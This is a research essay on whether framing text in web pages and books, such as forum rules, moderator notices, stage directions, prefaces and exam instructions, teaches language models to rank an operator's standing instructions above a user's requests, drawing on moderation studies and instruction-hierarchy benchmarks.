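# Framing instructions in web text and books, and what they teach language models about operator authority

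## What would a model have to read to expect an operator whose instructions outrank the user's?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Most people meet one as a chatbot on a company's website or in an app. The company usually writes standing instructions for the chatbot, which visitors normally do not see, and wants it to follow them even when a visitor asks for something else.

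Some of the ordinary writing that models learn from is framing text, which states how people are to write, perform or read other text in the same document or place. Examples include forum rules, stage directions, instructions on forms and websites' terms of service. Training on framing text might teach a model to treat the words at the top as binding on whatever follows, and so give more weight to a company's standing instructions, but this hypothesis could easily be wrong. Few experiments test it directly, and much of the case on either side is inference from the texts themselves and from studies that researchers designed for other purposes.

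### From continuing documents to answering customers

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. The developer collects ordinary documents and cuts them into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that, given the beginning of a document, the model puts as much probability as possible on the token that came next. Most of the documents are web pages, and developers add code, books, academic papers and encyclopedia articles. Crawled web pages make up 85.3% of Dolma, an openly published collection of three trillion tokens, according to *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026). A model that has only been through pretraining is called a base model.

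A base model continues documents rather than following instructions. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with textbooks, which sometimes print a wrong answer on purpose and then explain the mistake. A base model given a question followed by the word "Answer:" may well produce a wrong answer and an explanation of why it is wrong, because that is a good continuation of the document. To say that a base model "expects" something means only that it gives that continuation a high probability.

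Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or chat model. The developer trains it on example conversations and then rewards the replies that people or other models prefer. In the example conversations, special markers separate the messages and give each one a role (system, user, assistant or tool). Chan and colleagues do not expect these markers to occur in pretraining text. They also point out that, in training on examples, only the tokens of the reply count towards the score, so the model gets no practice in writing instructions.

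Suppose an airline builds a customer-service chatbot on a chat model. The airline is the operator, the person or company that deploys the model. It writes a system message, which normally comes first in the conversation and contains the operator's standing instructions. One line reads, "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." A passenger, who is the user, asks whether it is snowing in Denver. The model cannot both answer the passenger and follow the airline's instruction.

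The airline's instruction comes from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants the model to react as a new employee would, by guessing that the airline doesn't want to seem to give authoritative advice about delays and telling the passenger that it can't discuss the weather. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the corresponding document from the maker of ChatGPT, uses different names for the same arrangement. OpenAI calls the operator the "developer", reserves "system" for its own messages, and ranks the developer's message just below them. This report calls the operator's standing message a system message under either name.

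### Five features of the operator's position

To side with the airline, a model would have to pick up five features of the operator's position from its reading. A text can have some of these features without the others.

1. The instruction comes before the exchange. The airline wrote its line before the passenger typed anything, and it stands first in what the model reads.
2. It stays in force throughout. The ban covers the passenger's tenth question as well as the first, and nobody has to repeat it.
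3. It is addressed to the one who will answer. The airline is instructing the chatbot here, and telling the passenger nothing.
4. It comes from someone other than the later speaker. The passenger did not write the line and may not know that it exists.
5. It wins when the later speaker asks for the opposite. The passenger asks about snow and the chatbot still does not discuss it.

If a cookbook opens with "All temperatures are in Celsius", a model trained on it can learn that an opening statement holds for the next three hundred pages, and so write 180 where it might have written 350. This teaches the model nothing about operators, because the author addresses the statement to cooks rather than to a separate recipe writer, and no recipe ever calls for Fahrenheit.

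Which of two contradictory instructions a model should follow depends on whether they come from the same source. When one person gives both, the later one should normally win. A customer who orders a blue cover on Monday and a green one on Tuesday wants green. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a later instruction replaces an earlier one if both have the same level of authority, but not if the later one comes from a lower level. So a new message from the passenger overrides the passenger's earlier messages but not the airline's instructions. The model therefore has to work out who is speaking before it can use the order of the instructions to resolve a conflict. Text in which people change their minds, which must be very common, would teach it to follow the later instruction, and that is the wrong rule when a user contradicts a system message.

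*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of models that receive instructions from many sources, bases an instruction's privilege on how much the system or its designer trusts the source, so the wording alone does not settle its rank. Anthropic defines operators and users by their role in the conversation, not by what kind of entity they are, so an Anthropic employee who writes a system prompt counts as an operator.

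Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, observe that a change of source usually changes three things at once: the instruction's position in the input, the role marking on its message, and its label, meaning ordinary words such as "Operator policy" that name the source. A system message typically has all three. Ordinary documents have positions and labels of a sort ("Editor's note", "From the moderators"), but if Chan and colleagues are right, they lack role markers. Whatever a base model has learned about standing instructions must therefore be tied to position and wording, and something later has to connect it to the role marker.

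The operator's priority over the user has limits. Anthropic says its ranking is "not a strict hierarchy". Users have some entitlements that operators cannot remove, and operators can grant users more latitude than they would otherwise have. OpenAI puts its own rules above the operator's. These limits don't affect the airline's ban on discussing the weather, or most of the routine instructions about length, language and topic on which researchers test models. But they do mean that neither company wants the operator to win whatever the instruction. Both companies' documents also describe aims, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says explicitly that the Spec is not a claim that the company's models already behave this way.

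### Following a rule and ranking it

Most of the confusion about framing text seems to come from conflating instruction following with instruction hierarchy. As McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) distinguish them in *IH-Benchmark*, instruction following concerns whether a model satisfies a given instruction, while instruction hierarchy concerns which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict.

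The first quantity is the framing effect, which is how much more likely rule-abiding text becomes when the rule stands before it:

framing effect = P(text obeys the rule | rule stated) − P(text obeys the rule)

The subtraction matters because a notice that demands English can have almost no framing effect on a website where nearly everyone would write in English anyway, even if everyone complies.

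The second quantity needs a conflict case, a text in which two instructions to the same performer cannot both be followed. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, use cases as plain as this one: the system message demands at least ten sentences and the user demands fewer than five. Precedence is the share of such cases in which the performer follows the higher-ranked instruction and not the other:

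precedence = P(higher-ranked instruction followed | the two conflict)

People can follow an instruction when nobody objects and still set it aside when someone asks for something else, as an invented example shows. On a large language-learning forum, 5% of all replies are in French. Some threads open with a moderator's notice, "Replies in French only", and in those threads 95% of replies are in French as long as nobody objects. In one of every hundred threads with the notice, the person who started the thread adds "please answer in English, I'm a beginner". Because people are kind to beginners, only 4% of the replies in these threads are in French, and the rest are in English.

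The probability of French, given the notice, is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.04, or about 0.94. Subtracting the 5% gives a framing effect of 89 percentage points. Precedence is 4%. A base model that predicted this forum perfectly would reproduce both figures, so it would look obedient to the notice at the top of the page but drop it for nearly anyone who asked.

The arithmetic holds beyond this forum. Write *c* for the share of rule-governed texts in which somebody contests the rule, *a* for the rate of compliance when nobody does, and *p* for the rate of compliance when somebody does. Then

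P(text obeys the rule | rule stated) = (1 − *c*) × *a* + *c* × *p*

If *p* went from 0 to 1, the left-hand side would rise by only *c*. On the forum *c* is one in a hundred, so the framing effect would rise only from 89 points to 90 if the moderators went from winning no disputes to winning all of them. Where open disputes are rare, a large framing effect is almost no evidence about precedence, and a model can learn to predict rule-governed text very well while learning hardly anything about who wins a dispute.

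A test of precedence can mistake a model's default behaviour for deference to the operator. Suppose a model always writes in English, whatever its instructions. If the operator asks for English and the user asks for German, the operator's instruction prevails 100% of the time. If the requests are swapped, it prevails 0% of the time. The average of 50% looks like partial deference to the operator, even though the model ignores rank. Geng and colleagues address this by testing each instruction in the higher-ranked position. Their 1,200 prompts combine 100 tasks, six pairs of contradictory constraints and two assignments of rank. They also put both instructions in the user's message, with no difference in rank, to see which one the model follows by default. A similar precaution is to test each instruction alone. If a model can't write ten sentences even without a conflicting instruction, we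 learn little from its failure to write them when there is one.

Published percentages also use different denominators. Geng and colleagues report three shares that add up to one: replies that satisfy only the primary constraint (R1), only the secondary (R2), or neither (R3). R1 is precedence as defined above. But they also report R1 / (R1 + R2), which leaves out the replies that satisfied neither. If a model follows only the operator in 20 replies out of 100, only the user in 20, and neither in 60, precedence is 20% and the ratio is 50%. Laddha and colleagues likewise compute their rates over only the replies in which the model followed one of the given instructions.

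There is also some disagreement about what counts as a conflict. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) divides lower-ranked instructions into aligned ones, which the model should follow, and misaligned ones, which it should not. If an operator has set up a car-sales bot, a user's instruction to "use spanish" is aligned. The paper classes a request to explain the Navier-Stokes equation, from fluid mechanics, as misaligned, although the bot could explain the equation and still sell cars. Such cases test how a model interprets the implied scope of its job. They are not strictly conflicts, and a score that combines them with strict conflicts is hard to interpret.

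### What would make a prior usable

In statistics, a prior is what one expects before seeing new evidence. For a chat model, the new evidence is post-training. A usable prior for operator authority would be behaviour that the base model already has and that a little post-training could extend to system messages.

The assistant character may be one such prior. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the helpful assistant. A base model can already play the assistant crudely if its input looks like a dialogue, and an early version of this method put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. This raises the question of whether pretraining also teaches a model to expect an operator, who gives instructions at the start and then leaves, and whose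 instructions still hold when someone else objects.

"Little further training" sounds vague, but Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a way to state it exactly. They measure how much one has to add to a model, in bits, before it reaches a given score on a task. The addition is a program, which may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's internal numbers. A model θ is (*b*, δ)-adaptable to a task *T* if the shortest program that brings it to score δ is no longer than *b*:

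C(T_δ | θ) ≤ *b*

Here the task would be a set of cases where operator and user instructions conflict. A reply would score 1 if it followed the operator alone, and δ would be the desired rate of following the operator, say 95%. The smaller *b* is, the more usable the prior. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cutoff between small and large values of *b*, so they study the trade-off between *b* and δ. Avoiding a cutoff seems right for operator authority too, since usability is a matter of degree.

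A small *b* would not be enough, however. "If two instructions conflict, obey the first" takes fewer than fifty characters. If adding that sentence raised precedence to 95%, the result would show that the model can read a plain sentence, but not whether it leaned towards the operator beforehand. The leaning therefore has to show up in the base model without such a sentence. A suitable test would put a labelled standing instruction first, have a different speaker ask for the opposite, and check which instruction the continuation follows. Swapping the contents and reversing the order would serve as controls. Even then, a continuation that breaks the rule may only reflect how often people break rules.

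Chat models are poor evidence of what framing text teaches, because their developers may have trained them on an explicit ranking of messages. The cleanest test would compare two base models that differ only in whether their training data included framing text. If framing text supplies a usable prior, the model trained on it should need less post-training than the other to rank the operator's instructions above the user's.

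## Do forum rules, moderator notices and terms of service govern what people write under them?

The closest thing to an operator on the open web is probably a forum moderator, who sets the rules of a discussion and can delete what breaks them. In an invented thread on a bicycle-repair forum, the moderators have pinned a notice telling people to give the make and year of their bike and not to link to shops. Dana writes that the brakes on her 2014 Trek squeal and asks for a link to a shop that sells the right pads. Priya describes the pads without linking to a shop, and Tom posts a link. An hour later, a moderator deletes Tom's reply and writes that links to shops break rule 2.

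This comes close to the airline's case. The notice stands first, it covers the whole thread, and Dana didn't write it. It also conflicts with what she asks for, so Priya and Tom have to choose. But the moderators addressed it to everyone who posts, Dana included, whereas the airline was instructing only its chatbot. Other framing text on such a site fits less well:

| Text | Comes before the exchange | Stays in force | Addressed to the one who answers | Written by someone other than the asker | Wins if the asker wants the opposite |
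|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned notice | Yes | Yes, in that thread | Yes, along with everyone else | Yes | Depends on enforcement |
| Rules page | Yes, but on another page | Yes | Yes, along with everyone else | Yes | Depends on enforcement |
| Moderator's reply to a violation | No | Mostly concerns one comment | Yes, often by name | Yes | Usually, because the moderator can delete |
| Terms of service | Yes, but on another page | Yes | Yes, as one user among all | Yes | Seldom visible in the thread |

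These are judgements about typical cases. The last column matters most for operator authority, and it depends on what people and moderators do rather than on the wording of the rules.

### Many rules, unevenly enforced

Researchers have gathered 67,545 distinct rules from 5,225 communities on Reddit, a discussion site with over 100,000 active communities. In *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) sorted 183,000 rules from the 100,000 most popular communities into types such as civility, spam, format and staying on topic. They found that moderators don't enforce most rules.

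Some rules are very local. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2025), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, describe one community where every title must end with a question mark and another where people asking for relationship advice must give both parties' ages and genders in a set format. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025) points out that many communities nonetheless have similar rules, particularly when they share a platform.

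The mix of shared and community-specific rules affects what a model can learn. If every forum bans insults, a model can learn to avoid them without connecting this to a rule. A rule about question marks in titles that applies in some communities but not others is more instructive, because it helps to predict the titles. But the community's name predicts them just as well, and the name is on every page, while the rule may not be.

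### What happens when moderators post the rules

The best evidence that a notice changes what people write under it comes from an experiment on r/science, Reddit's science community, which then had 13.5 million subscribers. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes how a program pinned the rules to randomly chosen threads for 29 days. The notice warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic remarks and medical advice. The same rules applied in every thread, so the experiment varied only whether people saw them at the top. The moderators changed the community's code so they wouldn't know which threads had the notice.

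*Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms*, which Matias published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2019, covers 2,190 threads and 18,264 comments by newcomers. Without the notice, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of complying, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. The notice raised that chance by about 8 percentage points, and newcomers wrote 70% more comments.

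Eight points is a modest framing effect, and the effect was smaller across the whole community. In a first analysis of the data, Matias (2016) estimated 7.3 points for newcomers but 2.2 points for all commenters, presumably because regulars already knew the rules. He couldn't tell whether the notice changed how people behaved or who chose to comment. The difference matters a lot to a moderator but much less for what a language model learns, because the text under the notice is more compliant either way.

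Messages like this may have less effect elsewhere. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven kinds of message on 4,081 people entering a simulated social media feed, and none significantly changed how much they engaged with harmful content. This doesn't contradict Matias, because engaging with a post is different from writing one, but it is a reason not to assume that the 8-point effect holds across the web.

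Reddit has also tried intervening while people are still typing. Its Post Guidance feature compares a draft with patterns set by moderators, and can display a message or refuse the post. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues randomly gave the feature to about half of 97,616 users in 33 communities and followed each user for 28 days. Of the posts submitted without the feature, 56.5% were later gone, compared with 47.3% of those submitted with it. Part of the difference came from people giving up, since users with the feature submitted 13% fewer posts, but they still had 5.8% more posts survive.

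Some users seem to have learned how to get round the rules instead. Among people who submitted at least one post, moderators removed 17.7% more posts from those who had the feature, perhaps because they had reworded their posts just enough to pass the automatic filter. This comparison is weaker than the main one, because the feature affected who submitted anything. The experiment covered only desktop browsers, and the effects varied widely between communities. The bigger problem for a language model is that the messages appear only in the drafting window, so a crawler that saves the page afterwards gets the compliant post without the instruction that produced it.

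In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) studied how people behave after moderators remove their comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Comparing people before and after a removal isn't enough, because someone who has just lost their temper may calm down anyway. The researchers therefore used the delay before a removal, which exceeds two hours in about 40% of cases. They compared what people wrote during the delay with what they wrote after the removal, using as controls similar users who had also broken a rule but whose comments the moderators had not yet reached.

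People broke rules less often after a moderator removed one of their comments, both in the same thread (1,139 matched cases) and in other threads (775). The same method showed no clear effect on swearing or on how persuasive their comments were. The study covers only people who kept posting, and only their next comment. Correcting a particular person who then goes on writing is more like instructing a chatbot than pinning a notice is. But people usually don't return to the thread where they lost a comment, so most of their improved behaviour is on pages that don't contain the reprimand.

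None of these studies measured precedence, meaning whom people follow when a moderator and another user want different things. Users in r/science were not asking newcomers for memes, so a newcomer who posted one was not choosing between a moderator and another user. Measuring precedence would require collecting many threads like Dana's and counting how often people reply as Priya did.

### What moderators leave behind

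A model learns from a page as it stood when a crawler saved it, which may not include everything people wrote. Tom's link is probably gone by then. Reddit moderators catch most violations within 24 hours, according to *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), which collected 4.6 million comments that moderators removed over ten months. A short marker replaces the text of each removed comment, so people look more obedient in the surviving thread than they were.

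The size of this selection effect depends on how much people break the rules and how much of it moderators catch. Write *q* for the share of comments that comply when people write them and *r* for the share of violations that moderators delete. Then

share of surviving comments that comply = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*))

Suppose that newcomers comply 52.5% of the time without a notice and 60.9% with one, roughly as in r/science, and that moderators delete nine violations in ten. Among the surviving comments, compliance is about 92% without the notice and 94% with it. The notice raises newcomers' compliance by about 8 points, but the difference in the surviving text is only about 2 points. If moderators deleted every violation, the surviving text would show no difference.

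Comparing different forums errs in the other direction, by overstating the notice's effect. Suppose another forum has the same sort of people but no notice and no moderators. Its compliance stays at 52.5%, so the gap between the two forums is about 41 points, even though the notice itself raises people's compliance by only 8 points. A model trained on both forums will learn that a notice at the top strongly predicts compliant text below. That is correct about the web, and might even help the model follow an operator's instructions, but the association mostly reflects moderators deleting posts that break the rules.

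Moderation can also change which instruction seems to take precedence. On the language-learning forum imagined earlier, only 4% of replies were in French once a beginner had asked for English. If moderators deleted nine in ten of the English replies, 29% of the surviving replies would be in French. Moderated text can therefore follow the standing rule more often than its writers did, which gives some support to the hypothesis that framing text teaches operator authority. But if moderators also delete the beginner's request, the remaining text no longer shows a conflict between the request and the rule.

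It's hard to establish how often moderators delete open disputes about the rules. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) reports on 263,657 removed posts and comments from 100 communities. On average, moderators removed 102 items that didn't mention moderators for every one that did. This suggests that they don't make a habit of removing complaints about themselves, although such complaints may simply be rare.

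Removal rates vary widely. In the month before Matias's experiment, moderators of r/science removed about 52% of newcomers' comments. ChangeMyView's moderators removed 22,788 of 4.18 million comments from all users, or about 0.5%. Removals have also increased over time. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) puts the average number of removed comments per Reddit community near zero until 2014, at 197 in 2015 and at 606 to 845 in the following years. Total activity showed no such jump, and the paper attributes the increase to better moderation tools. Older threads may therefore still contain violations that moderators would delete today.

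Rule-breaking comments also disappear from sites other than Reddit. On Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, *Norm violation in online communities* (2020) found that moderators had removed 28% of the rule-breaking comments in its data and users had withdrawn 9% of them themselves. The largest group had disappeared for unknown reasons. Archives that copy comments soon after people post them retain some violations, but Park and colleagues could not recover about 21,000 removed comments from the archive they used.

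Moderators often leave an explanation when they delete something. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, collected 11.8 million such explanations from Reddit between 2021 and 2025, and bots had written 86% of them. About half cited a problem with the author's account, such as being too new or having too little "karma", Reddit's reputation score. Only about 1% concerned harmful or illegal content. A model could easily learn from these pages to write a removal message after a removal marker. It would learn much less about which words break which rule, because the deleted text is missing and, in about half the cases, wasn't the reason for the removal.

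If the violation isn't deleted, the page shows the rule, the violation and then a reprimand. A base model given the top of Dana's thread might reasonably continue with Tom's link and a moderator's rebuke. That continuation reflects moderators' authority over posters, but moderators enforce their rules by deleting things after they are posted. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) lists 12,336 removals of comments and links in public moderation logs, against 1,988 pinned posts or comments and 21 new rules. An operator is normally absent from the conversation, so nobody is there to remove a bad reply, and the chatbot has to apply the rule before it answers.

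### Rules for a crowd and instructions to an assistant

Even if everyone obeyed forum rules perfectly, the rules would still differ from an operator's instructions. "Be civil" and "No Politics" apply to everyone who posts, and they don't tell one person how to serve another. The airline's ban leaves the passenger free to mention snow, whereas Dana is under the same rule as Priya. When Priya refuses to post a link, she is keeping a rule that binds them both, not siding with an employer against a customer. A model could learn from many such threads that everyone on a forum writes in a certain way, and still have no expectation about what happens when a rule binds only one speaker.

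Question-and-answer sessions, in which one scientist takes questions from the public, look more like a chatbot's situation. Matias's first analysis included 24 of them. The pinned message in these threads was longer than the ordinary notice and told students and academics how to get a tag showing their expertise. It addressed the audience, not the scientist, who is in the chatbot's position. It also seems to have discouraged newcomers, who wrote about 65% fewer comments where it appeared, though 24 threads is a small sample.

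Some forum rules are a better match for operator instructions. On Reddit's ChangeMyView, moderators can remove a comment for not challenging the original post. This is a standing instruction about how to answer the poster, and it should apply even if the poster would prefer sympathy. A thread with the rule at the top, followed by a plea for agreement and several polite disagreements, would be a fairly good example of operator authority for a model to learn from. However, ChangeMyView explains its standards on a separate wiki page, so a saved thread may include the disagreements without the rule.

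### Rules on another page

Separation is a much worse problem for terms of service, which set a site owner's conditions for using the site. Their structure of authority resembles a deployed model's quite closely. Reddit's employees enforce site-wide policies on everyone, volunteer moderators add rules for their own communities, and ordinary users write under both. OpenAI uses the same three levels when it ranks its own rules, the developer's message and the user's message.

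But Reddit's site-wide policies are on their own pages. When developers treat each web page as a separate document, a model predicting the words of Dana's thread has the earlier words of that thread as context but not the policies. It can learn how terms of service read and how people write on Reddit without learning that the two are related. Many terms of service include a clause that ranks them against other documents, but that clause is also on the terms page rather than in the thread.

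Forum users occasionally mention the site's terms in a thread. If someone tells a poster that his link breaks the site's policy, a model trained on the thread gets part of the rule along with the conduct it governs. Such remarks usually come after the violation, though, and some developers delete lines that mention terms or policies when they clean their data.

A site's name could partly make up for the missing rules. If people write differently under different terms, a model can associate each style with its site. That works for a forum with millions of saved comments, but a new operator has no such record. If an airline bans its chatbot from discussing the weather, and the chatbot has never seen a page written under that ban, it can rely only on the ban itself.

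## What do stage directions, editorial notes and form instructions control?

Printed plays, books and forms usually have the instruction and the text it concerns in the same document, which avoids the main problem with terms of service. Plays also put instructions right next to dialogue, much as a chatbot's input does.

### Stage directions

An invented play opens in a railway waiting room with the direction "Throughout the act, MARTA answers only in questions." A stranded traveller begs her to just tell him when the next train leaves, and she replies, "Would you get on it?"

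This closely resembles the airline's chatbot. The stage direction comes first, applies to the whole act and concerns the character who will answer. The traveller didn't write it, doesn't know it exists and doesn't get the plain answer he wants. If such scenes were common in plays, they might be good training in siding with an operator.

In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975), the philosopher John Searle argues that a novelist pretends to make assertions, without meaning to deceive anyone, while a playwright mostly gives actors serious directions about how to pretend. For example, at the start of John Galsworthy's *The Silver Box*, Jack Barthwick seems to fall into a dining room after midnight. Galsworthy is telling an actor to stage a fall, not pretending to report one. Searle compares the text of a play to a recipe for baking a cake.

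The comparison covers the speeches as well as the directions, since Jack's first line is an instruction to the actor to say it. Suchy (1991), in *When Words Collide*, considers the extreme form of this idea, that a play consists entirely of stage directions. If that is right, a script contains only instructions. The actors carry them out on stage, so the script gives a model trained on it no examples of the instructions being followed.

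Searle's account also separates the actress from the character. The playwright instructs the actress, while the traveller appeals to Marta. Nobody has asked the actress for a train time, so she doesn't have to choose between two instructions. The scene therefore isn't strictly a conflict case, but a model sees only the name MARTA and might learn the same thing from the scene whether or not it counts as one.

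### One author on both sides

The bigger problem is that the playwright wrote both the direction and the reply. If she had wanted Marta to relent, she could have deleted the direction, or added "(relenting)" before a plain answer. Directions and speeches nearly always match because one person can change either until they do.

Brian Friel's *Wonderful Tennessee* contains a rare mismatch between stage directions and dialogue. Looby (2022) points out in *Stage Directions and the Insistent Narrator in Brian Friel* that the directions call for characters in their late thirties and early forties. In a 1999 edition, however, Terry says he last saw a certain island more than forty years ago, when he was seven, which puts him in his late forties. Looby suggests that Terry may be lying or mistaken, that the narrator behind the directions may be unreliable, or that the printer may have made an error.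 The mismatch can be explained without supposing that Terry is defying the playwright, and the 2016 edition removes it by changing the figure to thirty years.

In the terms used earlier, *c*, the share of texts in which somebody contests the rule, is therefore close to zero in plays.

Directions don't always help to predict speeches, either. *Speech2Action* (2020) trained a system on over 500,000 stage directions and over 500,000 utterances from screenplays to predict actions from dialogue. For example, the words "Please come in" suggest that someone opens a door. The researchers first had to find the verbs that speech could predict, because people sit and stand while saying all kinds of things. A direction to sit down therefore has almost no framing effect on the words that follow. Even when speech and action are correlated, that doesn't show whether the direction governs the speech or only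 describes the scene.

Stage directions are sometimes written after the performance. Suchy notes that publishers of acting editions often take them from the original production, so "crosses to the window" may record what an actor did on the first night.

Directions also tend to be worded as descriptions. A playwright writes "Jack falls into the room" rather than a command like an operator's "Do not discuss the weather". *Opening the Stage* (Trilcke, Kittel and colleagues, 2020) analysed 384 German plays and found a median of 1,639 tokens of stage directions against 20,270 of speech, so directions make up about 7.5% of a typical play. They contain relatively many names and words for how somebody does something, and relatively few pronouns and modal verbs such as "must". Between 1730 and 1930 they became longer and more like the speeches, which the researchers connect with a tendency for drama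 to take on a narrator. Some directions give an actor nothing to do, such as one Looby cites from *Wonderful Tennessee* that dates a pier to 1905.

A model might learn to treat a stage direction as a fact about the scene instead of an order. That could still be useful to an operator, because a fact about a character constrains her next line as much as an order would. Perhaps "The assistant never discusses the weather" would work better on a base model than "Do not discuss the weather", but this is a guess based on the form of the texts.

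In the theatre, where the writer and the performers are different people, the playwright's authority is disputed. Suchy quotes the theatre scholar Patrice Pavis, who holds that a production is not obliged to follow stage directions. In 1984 the American Repertory Theatre set Samuel Beckett's *Endgame* in a subway tunnel, although Beckett's directions call for a bare interior. His agents threatened to withdraw the rights, and the two sides compromised without going to court. This was a conflict between a standing instruction and the people carrying it out, but it did not change the script of *Endgame*, so a model could learn about it only from reviews and essays.

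### Characters who argue with the script

A few playwrights have put the argument into their plays. In the opening scene of Pirandello's *Six Characters in Search of an Author*, a theatre company is rehearsing another play, and the prompter reads out a direction that requires the leading man to wear a cook's cap. The actor asks, "Excuse me, but must I absolutely wear a cook's cap?" The Manager points to the prompter's book. When the actor calls the cap ridiculous, the Manager loses his temper and orders him to put it on.

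This has nearly everything the hypothesis needs: a written instruction, an absent author, a performer who objects, and someone who upholds the text. But six strangers walk in before the actors can play the scene, so we don't see whether the performer wears the cap. The strangers are characters whose author abandoned them, and they are much less deferential. One of them, the Father, claims that a character becomes independent "even of his own author" at birth. His stepdaughter threatens to leave when the Manager wants to tone down her story.

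In Friel's *Living Quarters*, a character called Sir reads aloud from a ledger that in effect contains stage directions. He says he needs only Tina for the moment, but Father Tom walks on instead. Looby explains that Sir's instructions are also lines in a script, so an unheard narrator is always directing the one the audience hears. If someone read that narrator's directions aloud, another unheard narrator would have to be directing the reader.

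A model can presumably learn from these scenes even though one person wrote all the parts, just as it can learn from novels how people talk to each other. But playwrights choose who wins according to what makes a good scene, and an actor who quietly puts on the cap gives them very little to write about. A model that learned about instructions mainly from drama might therefore expect people to resist them. Such scenes are also unusual, and in Pirandello's, the Manager enforces the script. He is in the room and can shout, which makes him more like a forum moderator than an operator.

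### Prefaces and editorial notes

An invented edition of a sailor's letters begins, "I have modernised the spelling throughout. Words in square brackets are mine." Like the cookbook's line about Celsius, this note helps a model predict the pages that follow, but the editor is telling her readers what she has already done. The sailor wrote the letters long before she edited them, and presumably used his own spelling.

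In *Introduction to the Paratext* (1991), the literary theorist Gérard Genette calls the titles, prefaces, notes and other material surrounding a work its paratext. These messages vary in force. An author's name gives information, the word "novel" on a cover is a request to consider the book a novel, and "Volume One" amounts to a promise. A preface can contain a command, as when Victor Hugo insists that his *Contemplations* "must be read as one would read the book of one dead".

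Hugo is commanding his readers, though. A reader who disobeys him by treating the poems as the work of a living man doesn't change the text, whereas a chatbot that disobeys the airline writes a different reply. Because a model learns from text, it can't learn whether anyone obeyed Hugo.

Genette also observes that no one has to read a preface, and that paratext is always subordinate to its text, in the sense that a preface exists for the sake of the book. An operator's message, by contrast, sets terms that the conversation has to meet.

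A preface also doesn't always come before the text in time. Genette mentions that the preface to *Thérèse Raquin* appeared four months after the novel, and that of the *Essai sur les révolutions* twenty-nine years after the book. Neither preface can have governed text that was already written. A model given only the order on the page could easily mistake such a preface for a standing instruction that the author then followed perfectly.

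Sometimes the text doesn't match the note. The opening note in Pirandello's play includes the words "The Comedy is without acts or scenes", but an English edition prints the note under the heading "Act I" and has a later heading that reads "Act III".

Editors do sometimes command what other people write next. A magazine might print "Keep letters under 200 words". If a contributor sends 300, the editor shortens the letter or leaves it out, so contributors look more obedient in print than they were, as they do on a moderated forum. The notice also applies to every contributor, and no reader is asking them for longer letters.

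### Forms and examination papers

An invented history exam has these instructions on its front page: "Answer TWO questions. Write in complete sentences. Do not use notes." They are the closest match in this group to an operator's instructions. The examiners wrote them, and they come first, cover the whole exam, and address the candidate, whose answers should come next. Tax forms and job applications work similarly, with lines such as "Leave box 7 blank if you were not employed."

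Published exam papers and forms are often blank. Examination boards release old papers for candidates to practise on, and government agencies post forms for people to fill in. Completed forms contain names, incomes and medical details, so there is good reason to keep them off the web. In a typical published paper, "Answer TWO questions" therefore comes before the questions and some empty lines. A model trained on many such papers would learn to write exam papers, so a base model given the front page might reasonably write another question instead of an answer.

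Some completed copies exist, including sample essays, specimen forms for Jane Doe, and textbook exercises with answers at the back. They can teach a model that answers comply with the instructions that come before them. But publishers mostly choose these copies to show how to follow the instructions properly, so they probably make people seem more compliant than they are.

In an examination, the same board sets the rules and asks the questions, so even a complete set of candidates' scripts would not include a third party asking candidates to break those rules. A candidate who disobeys the board by writing in bullet points may be short of time, but isn't following someone else's request.

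Translation exercises come a little closer. Under the heading "Translate into French", a textbook gives the sentence "Close the window and come here." The pupil translates the sentence rather than obeying it, and the answer key shows the French. The heading takes precedence over the instruction below it. Language textbooks contain a great many of these exercises, which could help a model to treat quoted text as material to work on. However, the sentence about the window isn't really a request to the pupil, whereas the airline's passenger is talking to the chatbot and wants an answer.

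Survey questionnaires sometimes include instructions for the interviewer, and these involve the missing third party, the respondent. An invented example reads, "Read each question exactly as worded. If the respondent asks what it means, repeat it and do not explain." The survey's designer gives the order but is absent from the interview, the interviewer has to follow it, and the respondent may well ask for the forbidden explanation. A transcript printed below these instructions would be an excellent example of operator authority if the interviewer obeyed them. But research organisations usually publish the blank questionnaire and a summary of the answers, so the text available for training a model includes the instructions without the conversation.

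The table applies the five features to typical examples of each genre. The entries are judgements from the form of the texts, not measurements.

| Text | Comes before the exchange | Stays in force | Addressed to the one who answers | Written by someone other than the asker | Wins if the asker wants the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage direction | Usually just before the words or action | Seldom beyond a speech or scene | To the actor, not the character | No, the playwright writes every part | Speech nearly always fits, without a real dispute |
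| Preface or editorial note | On the page, though often written later | Yes | No, to the reader | Nobody is asking | No dispute |
| Examination paper or form | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the same body sets rules and questions | No dispute, and often no answers |
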